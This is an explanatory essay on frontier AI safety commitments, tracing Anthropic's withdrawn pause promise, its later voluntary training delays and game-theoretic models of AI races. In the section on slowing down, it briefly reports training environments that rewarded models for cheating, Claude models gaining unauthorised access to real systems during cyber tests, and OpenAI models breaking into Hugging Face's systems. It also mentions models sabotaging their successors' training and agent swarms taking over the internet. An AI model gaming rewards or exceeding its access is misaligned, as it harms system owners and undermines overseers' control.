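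Companies may resist some safety measures more because they limit executives' freedom to decide than because of the expense. Ten of the twelve frameworks explain reasonably well how the company decides whether to develop or release a model. But most don't mention a senior executive dedicated to risk, seven don't mention internal audits, and none guarantees that outside evaluators can publish their findings without interference. An auditor costs very little compared with training a frontier model, but these measures would give executives less freedom to decide. This explanation also comes after the fact, but it fits the lack of information shared with governments better than a purely financial one.

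None of the scores measures whether companies keep the most expensive promise, which is to hold back a model they could sell. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. Compliance studies don't count a promise as broken if the company withdrew it before having to act on it.

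## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, two years and five months after making it. Outsiders can trace how the promise changed unusually closely, because the company keeps old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online and explained the biggest change at length. In its review of the policy's record that day, Anthropic (2026) listed several successes but no pause.

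### An exception that grew

Anthropic's pause commitment dates from the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund quote the company's earlier description of the policy as a public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" if its safeguards couldn't keep the risk acceptable.

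The promise to pause always had an exception. Version 1 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" building more powerful models so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, at a time when AI could help with the defence. Version 2 made the exception much broader by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

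Suppose a respectable rival is a month away from releasing a model that crosses Anthropic's weapons threshold, with somewhat weaker filters than Anthropic requires of itself. This would not be an extreme emergency, so version 1 would still require Anthropic to pause if its own safeguards weren't ready, while version 2 would probably let it continue. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would often have such a rival. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the policy's commitments were conditional in principle.

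Anthropic's log lists eight versions up to May 2026:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Original promise to pause, with an exception for extreme emergencies |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Broader competitor clause; six months between rounds of tests instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; separate thresholds for automating and for greatly accelerating AI research |
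| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower security standard, with more kinds of insider outside its scope |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No promise to pause; Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Explicit statement that Anthropic remains free to pause; clearer threshold for AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review and approve the reviewers |
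| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

Anthropic probably came closest to having to pause in May 2025, when it could no longer show that its newest models posed a low risk of helping with weapons. It therefore activated its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. That same month, Anthropic made what it called a minor revision to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new version, 2.2, the security standard did not require protection against any sophisticated insiders, whereas the previous text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised.

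The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic weakened the standard because it couldn't meet it. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025 and led the work on version 3, says that people had disagreed about what the standard required. In his view, stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access was unrealistic in the time available. He may well be right, but a promise to pause is meant to apply when a company runs out of time.

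In October 2024 Anthropic also reported some lapses of its own. It had finished a round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk to be minimal, and lengthened the interval between tests to avoid rushed work.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protecting model weights against theft by governments, which the old policy required at higher thresholds, is now only an industry-wide recommendation. Anthropic also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead of its current models, a practice it had come to see as too rigid.

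Some thresholds also changed. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy has a single, higher threshold for AI research, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic also added a category for models that might sabotage the training of their successors, and removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the categories it covers.

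It also removed the references to cyberattacks, which the old policy had listed only as a danger under assessment. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal. It soon looked like a mistake, because Anthropic was already training Claude Mythos Preview that February, and by June Amodei was citing that model as a reason for binding law.

Anthropic kept its safeguards, including the Level 3 protections, and now commits to them regardless of what its competitors do. It also kept an officer responsible for compliance, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its main procedures.

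The main additions concern disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic will publish a Risk Report that describes what its models can do, which safeguards it uses, how high it thinks the overall risk is and why it decided to go ahead. The reports also cover models that only its staff use, if Anthropic decides that these pose significant extra risks. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that the company doesn't treat as hard commitments, but it will publicly grade itself on them. It had met two goals by April. One required only launching ambitious research projects on security, and Anthropic then replaced it with more detailed goals.

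Under the new policy, Anthropic's commitments still depend partly on what its competitors do. Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if strong evidence shows that the safeguard works better and its cost is comparable. It may also justify a release partly by its marginal risk, meaning the danger the model adds beyond what rivals' models already pose. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the Risk Report. According to Karnofsky, if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must also compare its safeguards with those of competitors and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation.

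Marginal risk is an unreliable standard. If four companies each sell a model that could help a novice make a weapon, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little, so all four models stay on sale. Requiring the board's approval makes particular people answerable for the decision but doesn't change this reasoning.

### Testing the company's reasons

Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, everyone would recognise the danger and governments would respond. By early 2026, however, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, and the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

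This is a good reason to doubt that one company's pause would persuade anyone else, but a weaker reason for dropping the promise to pause, because the old policy already included a sensible way to handle unclear results. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, and it could have applied the promise in the same way.

The complaint that governments were slow to act was largely accurate at the US federal level, but California, New York and the European Union had all adopted rules that drew on company frameworks, as Anthropic noted. Williams and Freund argue that if the problem can be solved only collectively, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. They add that pausing would have been a credible sign of danger and might have led others to act. Karnofsky thinks people would more likely have seen it as a false alarm. No company tried a pause, so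 the record can't settle the question.

Anthropic also argued that some of the safeguards it would need at higher levels are beyond any single company. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security that could stop top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. That finding is about SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, but Anthropic also stopped promising SL4, the level below it. The company's leaders thought its models might need protection against state-backed attackers within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights by then without a pause or a slowdown almost as large.

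That is a reason to expect a long pause, which Anthropic had originally promised to accept. To defend withdrawing the promise, Anthropic also needs to claim that pausing alone would do more harm than good, which Williams and Freund identify as its main justification. The argument is that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Critics of voluntary rules had described this collective action problem in 2023. The argument is serious, but little about it was new in 2026, and Karnofsky says that the poor prospects for regulation weren't a recent discovery either. He describes the revision mainly as a correction of design flaws.

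### When declaring a danger is costly

The design flaw most relevant to other companies' frameworks is the incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. Under the old policy, declaring one of the higher thresholds crossed could have required Anthropic to pause, potentially for years. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

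Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic made a difficult judgement of this kind. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have created fairly little immediate work. Anthropic would have had to write the case about misalignment risks, and it was already publishing a similar report on sabotage. The next research threshold would have been much more demanding, because it called for security against state attackers.

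A company can reduce this incentive either by reducing the consequences of the declaration or by letting someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic mostly did the first. Its staff can now write that a risk is high without automatically stopping the company's work, so they will probably write more frankly. But their warnings also have less effect. Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic reports an unacceptable risk and releases the model anyway, people won't react as they would to a pause.

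Anthropic could have kept the consequences in place and let outside evaluators make the decision. Version 3.0 required independent review of Anthropic's Risk Reports only for extremely capable models, and only if the company had significantly redacted the report. Anthropic argued that there were no well-established organisations to do more. Williams and Freund reply that it could have helped create them by committing to use them. Version 3.2 went slightly further by letting the trust ask for a review.

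### How firm the promise sounded

Many people had understood the policy as an unconditional promise. Hubinger's 2023 defence of such policies was titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. One critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast to resist the Sirens. Others say that people made career decisions based on it.

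Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, but says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. He never saw a voluntary pause as a main purpose of these policies. His 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment partly supports him. It described companies delaying development when safeguards weren't ready, but also suggested escape clauses for when less careful developers were close to overtaking them.

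Other defenders argue that the policy clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, and that everyone knew the company could revise it. But people expected Anthropic to revise the details of its tests and safeguards, so even a reader who knew the policy could change might have been surprised when the company removed its main promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the change as abandoning many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

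Williams and Freund also fault Anthropic for failing to correct the impression. They were rather negative about version 3.0 at first, especially about the pause, but became more positive as they studied it. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. It could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the escape clause when the time came, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its models added little risk. They think dropping the promise openly was better than either. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting the new reports. By June, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all retreated from their own pledges to pause, though that doesn't show they were following Anthropic.

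Openly dropping the promise was clearly better than keeping one the company no longer meant to honour, but Anthropic had other choices. Williams and Freund suggest requiring minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Anthropic could also have replaced its open-ended promise with a limited one, such as a delay of up to two months if safeguards weren't ready. It would have lost some ground to competitors, but not years, and outsiders could still have held it to a definite commitment.

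### Slowing down without a promise

Anthropic then held back its own work several times, though no promise required it to. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what happened in the spring and summer. In April, the company imposed a freeze of about a month on changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which models learn by trial and error. Staff had been producing environments faster than they could check them. During the freeze, they found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, including some that rewarded models for cheating.

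In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, training on its riskier environments. Earlier in August, Anthropic had argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its guardrails, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed both pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

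By then more than a thousand employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter asks the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development, because each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower progress. In 2023, Amodei had thought the idea made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous behaviour from the models of the time. He changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development, and because the Hugging Face incident suggested to him that a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. But the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was to admit embedded evaluators.

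On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January because it had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it then had. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment. According to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it also paused the general release of new advanced models.

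The delay closely resembles what the 2023 policy promised, since the company held back a model because its safeguards weren't good enough. But Anthropic chose the standard itself and can decide when it has been met. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether outsiders could tell a real delay from a normal gap between training runs, when the company would use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators might also be able to check.

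Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". It would use up half of Anthropic's lead over a rival three months behind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, less than two weeks after they began trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but this rise does not support the idea that investors punish any company that slows down.

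### How much time the delays buy

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect of the training delay using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the median result, the six-week delay makes dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research, so better methods discovered in December can still be used in a run that starts in January.

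Anthropic's other new measure could matter more. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. It calls this an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping to the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would lose little during the wait because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

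Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Even a 60-day wait, the shortest he wants the law to require, would provide about a third of a year by Gould and Bostock's figures. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop, while Amodei is offering to slow to 85.

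These estimates depend on one group's model of a process that hasn't happened yet, and Lifland stresses that the figures for the waiting periods are very uncertain. The estimates also measure only the time gained. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the next model will be safer from its first day of training, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Critics who want years of delay are right that this step wouldn't provide them, but it could still improve Anthropic's security a good deal.

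### What one company's history can support

Sceptics had predicted much of this. Wasil, for example, saw the competitor clauses as a warning sign in 2023. Anthropic went further than using its clause. It removed the promise before it had to decide whether to pause over any model, and gave competition as the main reason.

Anthropic published the first framework, came first or second on all three of the scorecards compared earlier, and has many employees who joined because of its safety work. It was therefore probably the company most likely to keep an expensive promise without enforcement. Its withdrawal of the promise is fairly strong evidence, though from only one case, against relying on other companies' open-ended promises to pause.

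Supporters can point to what the policy achieved before then. Anthropic and Karnofsky both say it pushed the company to build much better filters against weapons-related requests, because many departments had to cooperate to meet a public standard. Both have an interest in saying so, but the filters exist, and some other companies have adopted similar ones. Anthropic could meet that standard in the time available, but it could not achieve security against the best state attackers. This suggests that voluntary commitments work better when they require a company to build something than when they require it to stop.

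The delays of late 2026 support neither side as clearly. They count against the claim that a leading company will never slow down alone, since Anthropic did so when it thought it could tolerate the consequences. But they don't show that voluntary commitments work, because no commitment required them. Anthropic's leaders chose to delay, and different leaders, or the same ones under more pressure, could choose otherwise. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that "we would stop" if he ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, but no outsider can check whether he still believes it.

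A law that only makes companies follow their own frameworks might not have stopped Anthropic from dropping the promise. SB 53 was already in force at the time, but it lets companies weaken their frameworks if they publish a justification. Anthropic also meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Companies may therefore be able to keep their strongest promises out of the document that a state can enforce.

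Amodei says Anthropic will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be better evidence of restraint than the original six-week delay, because rivals would have had time to catch up by then.

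## Models and experiments on competition and safety effort

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping the promise to pause. Economists and other researchers have modeled AI races to study when a company that cares only about its own profits would still hold back. A game between two companies is enough to show much of the reasoning in these models.

### Two companies and a prize of 10

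Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 10, and each can either take care or rush. Taking care costs 1. If both make the same choice, they split the market evenly, but a company that rushes against a careful rival expects to win 8 and leave the rival 2. Rushing can also cause a disaster that costs each company 20, whoever was responsible. The probability of a disaster is 0.1 if one company rushes and 0.2 if both do.

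If both take care, each gets 5 minus 1, or 4. If only one rushes, it expects 8 minus a tenth of 20, which is 6, while its careful rival expects 2 minus 1 minus 2, which is -1. If both rush, each expects 5 minus 4, or 1.

| A company's expected payoff | Rival takes care | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It takes care | 4 | -1 |
| It rushes | 6 | 1 |

Each company's payoff is 2 higher if it rushes, whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each if both had taken care. This happens even though neither is reckless or mistaken about the danger. Exchanging promises to take care wouldn't help, because each company would still gain 2 by breaking its promise, whether or not the other kept its own.

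An expected fine above 2 would make care the better choice whatever the rival does, because rushing would then yield less than 4 against a careful rival and less than -1 against one that rushes. If the regulator catches only one offender in four, the fine itself has to exceed 8.

A large enough private loss from a disaster would also make taking care the better choice. Suppose a disaster costs each company D. Against a careful rival, rushing brings 8 - 0.1D and taking care brings 4. Against a rival that rushes, rushing brings 5 - 0.2D and taking care brings 1 - 0.1D. Taking care is better in both cases once D exceeds 40, but a company worth less than 40 can't lose that much.

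These payoffs are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If a head start won only 5.5 of the market instead of 8, rushing against a careful rival would bring 3.5, and care would be the better choice whatever the rival did (the turning point is 6). A game like this can show what a race to the bottom requires, but not that real companies are in one. A head start must win a lot of business, or care must be expensive, relative to the part of the danger that falls on the company itself. None of these quantities is well known for frontier AI.

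### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race in which the number of competitors can vary. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 - e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", a measure of how much a team minds losing.

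Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. However, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. A team with many rivals probably wasn't going to win anyway, so it gives up less by gambling.

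More surprisingly, information usually makes things worse. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where capability matters more (μ = 2) and losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1).

| Chance of disaster if each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble by cutting safety. So does a leader that can see a rival close behind, until it is sure of staying ahead. Extra teams increase the danger except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to come first among five than among two. When μ, the importance of capability, is 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five.

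In the model, the danger comes from teams knowing how capable their rivals are. The state laws mostly require companies to disclose their safety practices, so this result is a weak argument against them. The teams in the model also choose only once, so none can react to what another has done.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors increase the danger. In their model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, divide limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

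This can be rational, and it also happens in the two-company game if the loss from a disaster is 30. Both companies still rush and each expects to lose 1, but a company that quit would expect to lose 3 because the other would keep rushing. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work. She says that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had stayed out, so the firm may as well try to win. An executive who is building AI can therefore be sincere when warning about it.

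The model also complicates proposals to limit computing power. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of those resources on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which would favor today's leading companies.

### What one company achieves by slowing down

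In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that can credibly commit to going slower leads its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This supports the idea of a race to the top, although the model assumes that the firm can make its commitment believable.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies a similar question quantitatively and reaches a less encouraging conclusion. In the model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research to accumulate. A catastrophe at any company wipes out all three, and each month of head start improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize.

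Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total danger. If a common rule binds all the companies and maximises their joint profit, they accept another month of delay whenever V is at least r, the monthly discount rate. A company deciding alone accepts it only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N - 1)π.

N is the number of companies, κ measures how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each company counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The other term is the gain from taking the prize from rivals. With Gan's numbers, the common rule requires a V of 0.25 per cent a month, and a racing company requires 8.3 per cent.

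The model covers the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Racing companies complete this period in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, while companies under the common rule take 69 months with a 6 per cent chance. The rule is based only on the companies' own interests, so in this model they would gain from being bound by it even if the effects on everyone else were ignored.

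If just one company cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points to 57 per cent. That reduction is very large for one company, though only 27 per cent of what the common rule achieves. But the company's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to roughly one in eighty by Gan's formula for the odds. If it cuts research only to 10 per cent of its computing power, it finishes about ten months after its rivals and keeps about a one-in-five chance of winning, but the chance of catastrophe falls only to 68 per cent. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold.

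Rivals don't always slow down in response. For small changes, they slow down only if the prize is more than N(N - 2) times what each company would keep without winning it, where N is the number of companies. This threshold is three times with three companies and fifteen times with five. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' hopeful result may therefore depend on how the market divides its rewards.

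The September 2026 White House accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. Even if its audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety research from 5 to 25 per cent, the companies would respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent. Immediate publication of all capability research would lower the chance much more, because no company could get ahead. But real open releases are late and partial, and the model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also read the published research.

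Gan took the 75 per cent and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose κ so that the companies would race at the assumed speed, so the model can't be evidence that competition causes the racing. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 per cent, the model also can't reproduce the assumed speed, because the companies' impatience and neglect of the danger to others would already make them go faster. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of that chance were 5 to 10 per cent. The comparison between one company's restraint and a common rule is more useful than any of the individual percentages.

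A companion paper, Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), examines what a safety commitment could achieve if a company kept it. Anthropic's original pause commitment worked roughly like a ceiling on danger without a limit on delay. A company worried about rivals would want both a ceiling on monthly danger and a guarantee that no model arrives more than, say, a year late.

Whether a company can promise to limit both its final model's danger and its delay depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, safety research must cut the final model's danger by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings. Each halving is assumed to take 2.9 months even with all the company's computing power, so the work needs at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 per cent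 as productive as assumed, no plan can keep both promises.

Gan also constructs a plan that works if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed level. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its normal development path a year late while using the growth in its computing power to continue safety research. Customers get no computing power for the full 30 months. A company that depends on subscriptions could hardly do this without outside support, so a promise that is technically possible to keep can still be commercially unworkable.

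### When a promise can hold

In the two-company game, promises failed because the companies played only once. Suppose they play again with every generation of models, and each promises to take care as long as the other does. A company that rushes gains 2 immediately, then loses 3 in every later round, because both companies rush and get 1 instead of 4. If the chance of another round is at least 40 per cent, a company gains nothing overall by breaking its promise.

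This makes competitor clauses, which Wasil criticised, look more reasonable. In a repeated game, the clause deters a rival from rushing, whereas an unconditional promise would let the rival rush every time without consequences. But the clause has to respond to what the rival actually does, because a company that invokes it on mere suspicion can start the race it was meant to prevent.

The argument also assumes that companies expect to keep competing. If one generation of models might permanently decide who wins the market, or cause a disaster that ends the competition, the threat of rushing the next generation becomes a weaker deterrent. Companies that expect AI to start improving itself soon may think they are already close to the last round of competition.

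Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse a richer version with two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. While the most capable model stays within what safety knowledge can handle, there is no danger. Beyond that point, a disaster can end both firms' profits. The rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability is α, and the rate at which it shrinks with the rival's is β. The outcome depends on λ, a single rate that summarises how dangerous racing would be:

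- If λ is below (1 - g)(α - β), firms starting level race, and they can't sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between that value and (1 - g)α, the firms may either race or keep to the safe pace, and neither gains by changing its strategy alone.
- If λ is above (1 - g)α, keeping to the safe pace is stable, and constant racing isn't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. A public promise could help most between them, because each firm is content to go slowly if it expects the other to do the same. The promise would not need enforcement if the firms believed it, but a firm can't create that belief just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with λ at 0.9, a leader that slows until its racing rival catches up does about 1.5 per cent worse than if it had raced. That loss is small but enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing.

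Firms race below the lower boundary because the danger to their own profits is small. The danger to everyone else could still be enormous, since the only harm the model includes from a disaster is lost profit. The case for law would be strongest in this range because a voluntary promise would be weakest there.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a model's capabilities until release, so that a firm that breaks its promise builds a lead before anyone can respond. In the middle range, provided the danger never rises too high, firms keep to the safe pace only if this delay is short enough. Delay also makes restraint harder to sustain in the repeated two-company game. If a rival needs two rounds to notice the rushing, the chance of another round must be at least 63 per cent, instead of 40, to deter it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay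 by reporting on models before their release.

Transparency helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model but usually hurts in Armstrong and colleagues', because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn. That assumption is more realistic for now, since frontier developers release AI models every few months and watch each other closely. Armstrong and colleagues' model might be the better guide to the final stage of a race, if firms have no time to respond.

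Promises among larger groups face another difficulty. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) model people who can follow a safety or ethics norm by giving up a fraction c of what they have. If too few members of a group follow it, then with probability r everyone in the group loses a fraction m. Whatever the number of followers, those who ignore the norm do better than those who follow it by c. A person gains by following it only if their own choice might bring the group up to the required number.

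For example, suppose 60 per cent of a group must follow the norm, following it means giving up a tenth of what a person has, and failure would make them lose half on average (r × m = 0.5). Following is then worthwhile if the chance of being decisive is above 20 per cent. If each of the others has a 50 per cent chance of following, that chance is 37.5 per cent in a group of five but only 14 per cent in a group of twenty. LaCroix and Mohseni simulated a population of 100 in which people tend to copy those who do better. They concluded that cooperation is most likely in small groups, when it requires little sacrifice and people think failure is very risky.

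By that standard, an agreement among the five or six leading companies has better prospects than one among the twenty Seoul signatories, at least if the promise is much less burdensome than a pause. The model also assumes that everyone who says they will cooperate does so, but it is disputed whether AI companies would.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues model developers who can choose whether to sign a safety agreement. Those who sign and then break it face a penalty from the other signatories or from an institution. Han and colleagues find that this works better than punishing all risky development, which can also suppress fast work that would have benefited society.

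Suppose the companies in the two-company game can sign a pledge that takes effect only if both sign, and that breaking it lowers a company's payoff by 3. A company that rushes then gets 3 instead of 6 if its rival is careful, and -2 instead of 1 if its rival also rushes, so both do better by keeping the pledge. Signing is safe because the pledge binds a company only if its rival signs too. But the pledge is no longer voluntary once both have signed. The White House accord has no such penalty, and a company can avoid SB 53's penalty by rewriting its framework before departing from it.

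### Paying people to race

All these models assume that decision-makers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed what people did in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 338 of them, whose average age was 28.5. South Africans made up 44 per cent.

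Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They also earned points each round. Two Safe players got 1 each and two Unsafe players got 2 each, but if their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. Participants also got £2 for taking part.

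A player who won or tied the race might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game, for a player who had always chosen Unsafe, and proportionally lower for a player who had chosen it less often.

After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent versions, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data that people would play more safely at 90 per cent. In the 10 per cent version, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices.

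The rules explain some of this, because they reward a small amount of risk-taking. In a nine-round race against a player who always chooses Safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 points. Choosing Unsafe once wins the race outright and, even in the most dangerous version, adds only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so the expected payoff rises to about 99 points.

The clearest pattern was that participants responded to each other's choices. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do so next were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. This would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to roughly 65 to 70 per cent.

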